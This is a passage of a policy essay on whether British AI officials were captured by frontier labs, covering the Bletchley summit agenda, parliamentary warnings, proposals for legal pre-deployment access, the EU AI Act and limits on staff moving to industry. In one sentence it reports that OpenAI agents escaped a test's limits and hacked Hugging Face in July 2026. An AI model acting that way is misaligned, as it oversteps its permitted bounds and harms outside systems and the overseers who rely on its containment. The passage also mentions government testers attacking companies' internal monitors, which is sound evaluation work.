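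The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observed that most Asian governments paid little attention to British ideas about AI regulation, and saw Bletchley as a potential breakthrough. UKTN (2023) reported that some people thought it could define Sunak's legacy. Clifford's evidence to MPs supports this reading. He said that if someone had asked the organisers in the summer whether they would settle for getting AI safety onto the international agenda, "we probably would have".

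Together, these sources could have produced the Bletchley agenda without the labs' help, though it is also possible that the labs persuaded Sunak and the other sources merely made that easier. The existence of these other sources does rule out the common inference that the agenda must have come from industry because industry was also talking about frontier risk.

### Where the labs wanted something different

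On some questions, the labs disagreed with Bengio, the security services or the campaigners. If officials had absorbed the labs' outlook, they would probably have favoured the labs' positions on those questions.

The companies' influence on the framing was clearest on the question of whether to keep building more capable models. Donelan's roundtable was titled "What should frontier AI developers do to scale capability responsibly?", which presupposed that developers would keep scaling. The session covered companies' promises to add protections as their models became more dangerous, and Anthropic had published such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Companies didn't invent this approach alone, since ARC Evals, the non-profit testing group that worked with the Taskforce, had helped to develop it. But it suited them well, because they would write the policies, choose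 the thresholds and continue training models in the meantime.

Not all attendees accepted the premise. The summary of Donelan's session records a continuing debate about how far to scale and whether scaling was inevitable, and participants in the session on loss of control raised the idea of a pause. Neither discussion led to anything, and the companies' own approach spread instead. Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind. The labs seem to have had more influence over the proposed solution than over the list of dangers.

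The British government adopted the definition and the account of the danger in Anderljung and colleagues' paper, but not its proposals for regulation. Anderljung and colleagues had argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They wanted compulsory registration and reporting, a regulator with enforcement powers, and possibly licences for the most advanced models. Altman had told American senators in May 2023 that he favoured licensing. Sunak, however, said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and Mian told MPs a week after the summit that the government saw no need for an AI bill because regulators had not shown that they lacked powers.

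The Conservative government had its own reasons to avoid regulation. Ministers did not have to adopt anyone else's view, because their March 2023 white paper already relied on existing regulators and proposed no immediate new law. Some companies may have asked for laws they did not expect to get, and been delighted when they didn't get them. Kak feared that the summit would lead to rules favouring the big companies, but no such rules have followed in Britain.

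The publication of model weights is probably the clearest test. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private, while Meta and Mistral published theirs. Restrictions on publishing weights would have hurt the three labs' competitors, but there was also a respectable safety argument for them. An official who had come to share the three labs' views could have supported restrictions in good faith.

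The summit didn't recommend restrictions on open models. The roundtable on unpredictable advances called these models a "particular concern" for misuse, but asked for an open discussion of their benefits and risks. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that they might be dangerous and might also help innovation and transparency. Clifford told MPs that the issue was one of the hardest, set out both sides, and explained that the government had invited Mistral because its focus on open models made it "an important voice to have at the table". One would not expect an official captured by the labs to treat their competitors this way.

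The chair's summary also lists more demanding ideas that attendees raised. One was that in some circumstances a developer should have to prove a model safe before release, with governments presuming it dangerous until then. Another was that governments should test models early in training, when training would be easier to stop. Several participants thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Officials left these ideas for later summits. Delay was convenient for the labs, but it was also the obvious choice for a host who wanted China, the United States and the European Union to sign the same declaration within two days.

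### From safety to investment

The summits' agenda changed completely while Britain continued to rely on the labs. If that reliance had set the agenda, the agenda should have stayed roughly the same unless the labs changed their minds.

The Seoul summit was recognisably a successor to Bletchley, but the Paris summit was not. In Paris, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. By the time of the New Delhi summit a year later, the organisers had replaced "safety" with "impact" in the title.

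The Institute was still supplying evidence about danger. It helped with Bengio's full science report, which came out just before the Paris summit and was far more thorough than anything the Taskforce had shown at Bletchley. The evidence made little difference to the French, who organised the summit around other topics. This suggests that the Institute's evidence never controlled the agenda, even at Bletchley, where it helped a host who already wanted to talk about frontier risk.

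This comparison has an obvious weakness, since the host changed each time. France and India did not rely on a British institute, so their summits can't show how British dependence affected British officials. But British policy moved in the same direction. Within days of the Paris summit, Peter Kyle had renamed the Institute and signed the first of the memoranda on "AI opportunities". A change of government, a weak economy and a new administration in Washington explain this more easily than any change in the Institute's access to models.

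The labs' positions also changed, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed the Californian safety bill that Amodei had also criticised. In May 2025 Altman, who had recommended licences two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". A critic could therefore argue that officials followed the labs throughout, shifting from talk of catastrophe to talk of growth when Altman did.

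This argument doesn't account for Anthropic, which didn't make the same shift. Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to pay more attention to the risks. That same week, Anthropic became the first lab to sign a memorandum with Kyle's department. Officials could not have been following both companies, and Anthropic was complaining about the government's direction. OpenAI and the British government were more likely both responding to the new administration in Washington, which disliked talk of AI safety, and to the enormous sums that investors were putting into AI.

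Another kind of dependence fits the later period better. The memoranda show that by 2025 the British government also wanted the labs' investment and software. That gave it a reason to talk about growth that did not depend on the Institute's existence. This is closer to ordinary lobbying and industrial policy than to cognitive capture, because ministers can want a company's money without believing what it says about the future.

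The AI Now Institute objected to the new agenda as well. Its *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* criticised the Paris summit for the prominence of military AI and for "AI race logics", the assumption that each country must build as fast as it can to beat its rivals. AI Now thought the Bletchley agenda focused too much on the distant future, and the Paris agenda too much on building AI quickly. If both agendas count as proof of industry's influence, it is hard to imagine a summit agenda that would count as evidence against it.

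AI Now's position looks more consistent given what the summits left out. Neither Bletchley nor Paris produced a binding rule for the companies, and neither did much about the concentration of power that Kak had complained of in 2023. The closing statement in Paris did mention avoiding market concentration. Britain refused to sign it, though a government spokesperson gave other reasons: the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security.

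## Safeguards against capture and what became of them

On 2 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned ministers in *Large language models and generative AI* that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". The committee, which had heard from 41 expert witnesses, thought companies might capture officials by lobbying them. It also described what amounts to cognitive capture, in which officials without technical knowledge might "come to rely on a narrow pool of private sector expertise" and groupthink could leave the dominant view without systematic challenge.

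The peers also thought that policy had narrowed during 2023. In July ministers disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on spreading the use of AI through business and society. In September they also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, two days after the Taskforce announced its own board of AI researchers and security officials. The minister, Viscount Camrose, said the government needed to be agile. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the work remained balanced even if the rhetoric had changed. The peers found some support for this, including a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI, though the Institute had £100 million for two years.

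The committee concluded that attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It wanted more work on near-term risks and much more on commercial opportunity. Some witnesses who warned about capture had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in challengers to the big AI businesses, told the peers not to let those businesses form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". The firm had an incentive to say this whether or not it was true. The peers knew this, and wrote that developers of open and closed models each wanted rules that suited them.

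They wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. They also found no link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the change in policy.

### What the peers proposed

The committee asked the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and to measure how new rules and standards affected it. It said officials should build "red teaming" into their work, meaning that someone is assigned to challenge a proposal before ministers adopt it. The Ministry of Defence already did this, and the committee referred to earlier parliamentary work on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war. The committee also said the department should train its officials better, publish proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation, and appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise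 the Institute.

Of these, the competition test is aimed most directly at the effect on policy, but it would detect only one kind of capture. It would show the harm if the labs persuaded ministers to require a licence that start-ups couldn't afford. But if the labs persuaded ministers not to legislate at all, the test would detect no harm, because no competitor would be worse off. This second outcome is closer to what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared.

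Red teaming and consultation would address the risk that the Institute adopts the industry's view. In a consultation on benchmarks, a trade union or a disability charity could ask why the Institute was testing for one harm and not another. The Institute couldn't publish its questions about weapons, but it could consult on which subjects to test. Neither measure would help it gain access to unreleased models.

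### The exchange with ministers

In the government's response of 17 April 2024, Donelan (2024) agreed that it was important to guard against conflicts of interest. Everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare them, and the department handled them through a process its most senior civil servant had agreed. She said nothing more about capture. She left competition mainly to the Competition and Markets Authority, which was about to get new powers over digital markets, and did not take up the proposal for red teaming.

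In her covering letter, she also pointed out that industry had praised the government's approach, and named Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its supporters. Their approval doesn't prove capture, but it was odd to cite it to a committee that had just warned about their influence.

The committee's chair, the Conservative peer Tina Stowell, replied on 2 May that she was disappointed to see no public commitment to stronger governance against capture, and that this "needs to go beyond declaring interests" (Stowell, 2024). She was right, since a register of shareholdings wouldn't show if everyone involved had learned the subject from the same few companies.

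In a second letter, dated 16 May, Donelan (2024) answered that the government had brought technical expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality", citing as evidence a team "with experience from leading AI companies". This addressed the worry that officials would have to rely on outsiders' judgement, but not the worry about groupthink, which hiring from those companies could make worse. She promised no new safeguards, and six days later Sunak called the election.

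The committee made progress on one request, for more openness about conflicts of interest in senior AI jobs, when the department published its register that October under Labour. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records Stowell welcoming this on 21 November as "a really good example to everyone else". She still warned of capture by established technology companies. She was troubled that Peter Kyle had argued for treating such companies like nation states, and asked for an assurance that ministers meant to deter their bad behaviour, "not defer to it".

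### A legal power to demand access

A law could require a lab to give the Institute a model before release, for a set period and with its safeguards turned off. This would directly limit the labs' power to set the terms, and the government would depend on them less, though only for access. Officials would still need people who could interpret what they received, and those people might think as the labs do. Ministers could also still ignore the results.

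Both main parties have accepted that binding rules will eventually be needed. In April 2024, Donelan wrote that some binding measures on the most capable systems "will ultimately be required", but that the government would not rush to legislate before it understood the risks. She promised an update by the end of the year on new duties for developers. Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government's King's Speech in July 2024 said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and named no AI bill.

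In November 2024, Kyle said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. By June 2025, ministers had delayed the bill in favour of a wider one that would also cover copyright. That bill had not become law by late 2026.

Pressure grew again after the incidents of summer 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter questioning Clifford's two jobs, Chi Onwurah, writing for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report listed pre-market testing by regulators among the problems with existing protections. *Human rights committee calls for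 new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wanted a new oversight body with strong powers to regulate the whole AI supply chain. The committee, which was concerned mainly with matters such as discrimination and privacy, had identified much the same gap as the people worried about bioweapons.

The government's answers were warm but vague. Narayan (2026) told another committee on 23 September that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued on 12 October, he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also said that companies should not release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, but he had no power to enforce this.

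A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it far more broadly, saying ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models and punish those that refused. On Smith's reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

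Even if Smith is right, the amendment would be poorly suited to securing pre-deployment access, because an unreleased model isn't yet supplying a power station. It might let officials investigate a model after something had gone wrong, which is valuable but isn't the access Sunak announced in June 2023.

The amendment did not satisfy MPs either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why safety concerns had led them to leave. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from the Institute last. Five weeks later, the committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and lacked both powers of access and a power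 to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The MPs suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international convention.

### What the EU and the United States can do

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

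A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

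On paper the AI Office is therefore much stronger than the Institute, but its powers are mainly for checking whether companies obey the Act once a model is on the European market. The Act does not require companies to get approval before release, and it does not give the AI Office automatic access to each new model. A model that goes only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 did, might never fall under the AI Office's powers, whereas the Institute had at least some hope of getting access by asking.

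The United States has tested models mostly through voluntary agreements between the companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Institute's American counterpart. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models from the British in September 2026 when the White House asked them to.

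The US government did not need a testing law to influence AI companies. The companies are American and sell to the US government, so its requests are hard to refuse. This complicates the case for a British statute. If UK law required a company to provide a model and the US government asked the company to withhold it, the company would probably do as the US government asked.

### The case against compulsion

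The best argument for the voluntary system is that the labs have sometimes given the Institute more than a law would have required. The Institute has tested models without their safeguards and attacked the monitors that companies use internally. A bill drafted in 2024 might not have mentioned those monitors. Once a law defines what a company must provide, the company can provide only that, and its lawyers may advise engineers not to talk freely to officials who could use the conversation against it.

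This is a real drawback, but Parliament could limit it. The law could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more. It could also keep the testers separate from whoever imposes penalties, which would build on ministers' old insistence that the Institute "is not a regulator". It is uncertain how much informal cooperation would survive, but the cooperation that critics of compulsion want to protect did not get the Institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Mythos 5.1.

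Companies could also release their models elsewhere. The MPs acknowledged that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. GovAI research cited by Smith found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames "regulatory friction", but a frontier AI law can't have caused the UK's 7%, because Britain doesn't have one. The difference of four percentage points is a better rough guide to the effect of the EU's additional rules, though the EU's privacy and competition law may account for part of it.

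Four points might still matter if they included the best models. The government is using frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, and the Cabinet Office credits two pilots with helping to identify and fix more than a thousand weaknesses. Attacks on those systems would continue during a dispute with OpenAI. If a minister threatened to keep a model out of the country, the company would know that doing so would harm Britain's defences as well as the company's sales.

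A company could also comply with a law requiring access without helping the testers. It could hand over the model only a few days before release, limit testers to a handful of attempts at each task, or give them more documents than they could read. With too few attempts, testers could miss a rare ability whether access was required by law or voluntary. A useful law would have to specify the testing time and number of queries or let officials set them, which officials could do sensibly only if they understood the models.

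The AI Office faces the same problem. It can appoint outside experts, but people who know frontier models well are as scarce in Brussels as in London. Legal powers would let the Institute insist on answers, but it would still need staff who could judge them.

### Publishing the agreements and the refusals

Ministers could publish the terms of access without waiting for Parliament. In 2024, MPs asked them to name the companies that had refused access, but they have not done so, and the detailed agreements remain private.

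Publishing the terms of access would let outsiders see how much control the labs have over them, though it would not end that control. For each model, the Institute could state when access began, how long it lasted, whether the safeguards were off, whether the company could delay or block a report, and which requests the company turned down. None of this would reveal a test question or help anyone build a weapon. The Institute could publish a few months after the model's release, when a rival would learn little of commercial value.

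A lab that is named might give less access next time. The only evidence against this is that Google DeepMind still signed its memorandum after the parliamentarians' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, though that criticism came from politicians, not the Institute. A legal right of access to the next model would remove most of the fear, so publication would be easier if the law came first.

Publishing the agreements would also help settle arguments about capture that nobody outside government can settle now. If the agreements gave companies no say over reports, critics would have to drop one of their main suspicions. Publication would do little about shared assumptions, because contracts don't show which questions officials no longer think to ask.

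### Expertise from elsewhere

The peers wanted secondments from universities and civil society as well as industry, to keep the government from adopting the industry's view. A researcher who has spent ten years studying discrimination in hiring software will probably notice different things from one who has spent ten years at OpenAI. People from other regulators would bring experience of dealing with evasive companies, which the Taskforce left out when it counted years of experience in frontier AI.

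Much of the relevant knowledge exists only in the companies. The peers heard that high computing costs increasingly kept universities out of research on large language models. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company that favours open models, told them that the skills people gain from working on commercial models are often those that AI safety needs most. An Institute staffed entirely by academics and former bank inspectors would be less likely to share the labs' outlook, but also more likely to miss what a model could do.

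Universities also have ties to the labs, though such ties evidently don't determine what a person thinks. Neil Lawrence, who holds a chair at Cambridge named after DeepMind, was one of the witnesses who warned the peers of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture".

A staff that includes people with and without industry ties, and has a formal duty to disagree, seems more promising than one that excludes anyone with such ties. For example, before the Institute published an important evaluation, it could ask a few people who had no dealings with the company to argue that the draft was too lenient. Ministers and MPs also need some technical knowledge, or good advice will have no effect on policy. In the November 2024 debate, the Labour peer Jim Knight complained that the House of Lords left technology to "a small group of usual suspects", in which he included himself.

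### Public computing power

State-owned computers would reduce one part of the Institute's dependence. With enough of them, its researchers could run and retrain any model whose weights are public, as often as they like, without telling the developer. At least in hacking, the best of these models can do roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. The Institute still couldn't examine a closed model that a company refused to share.

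Public computing power would also let academics do work that now requires a job at an AI lab, which would give the Institute more places to recruit from. That might weaken the industry's influence on how officials see AI, though it would take years.

The government's record on computing is uneven. In its April 2024 response, the Conservative government described spending £300 million on two supercomputers, in Bristol and Cambridge, a further £500 million to expand the programme, and a much larger machine planned for Edinburgh. Labour cancelled the Edinburgh project soon after taking office, which Stowell said sent "the wrong message", and then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. In the same 2024 response, the Conservatives also counted Microsoft's £2.5 billion and Google's $1 billion of investment in British data centres as part of the country's progress on computing. Those investments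 don't make the state any less reliant on technology companies, though they may be good for the economy.

The peers had also asked ministers to explore a "sovereign" language model, one that Britain would own or control. Public employees who built one would have learned to do the work that officials otherwise learn about from the labs. Ministers answered that such a model was unsuitable at that stage and might not be feasible. They had a point about cost, because the builders would have learned less each year from a model that lagged far behind the leading ones.

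### Limits on moves to industry

If officials had to wait before joining a lab, the hope of a job there would influence their judgement less. The studies of financial regulators suggest that this effect may matter little for testers. The case for a waiting period is stronger for people who negotiate access, advise ministers on legislation or know the government's plans. In her questions about Clifford, Onwurah asked how the government would stop anyone from passing on commercially valuable information. A waiting period helps with that because such information goes out of date.

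A long ban on all departing staff working in AI would probably harm the Institute. It already pays far less than the labs, and engineers might well turn down a job there if they had to spend two years outside the field afterwards, because the field changes every few months. The government could pay people during a shorter ban, as some banks do with departing traders, but it would need to fund this.

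Rules about leaving also don't address the beliefs people bring with them. Irving, who left to start a non-profit, would have satisfied any waiting period, but he had arrived with his "AI lab blinders" on.
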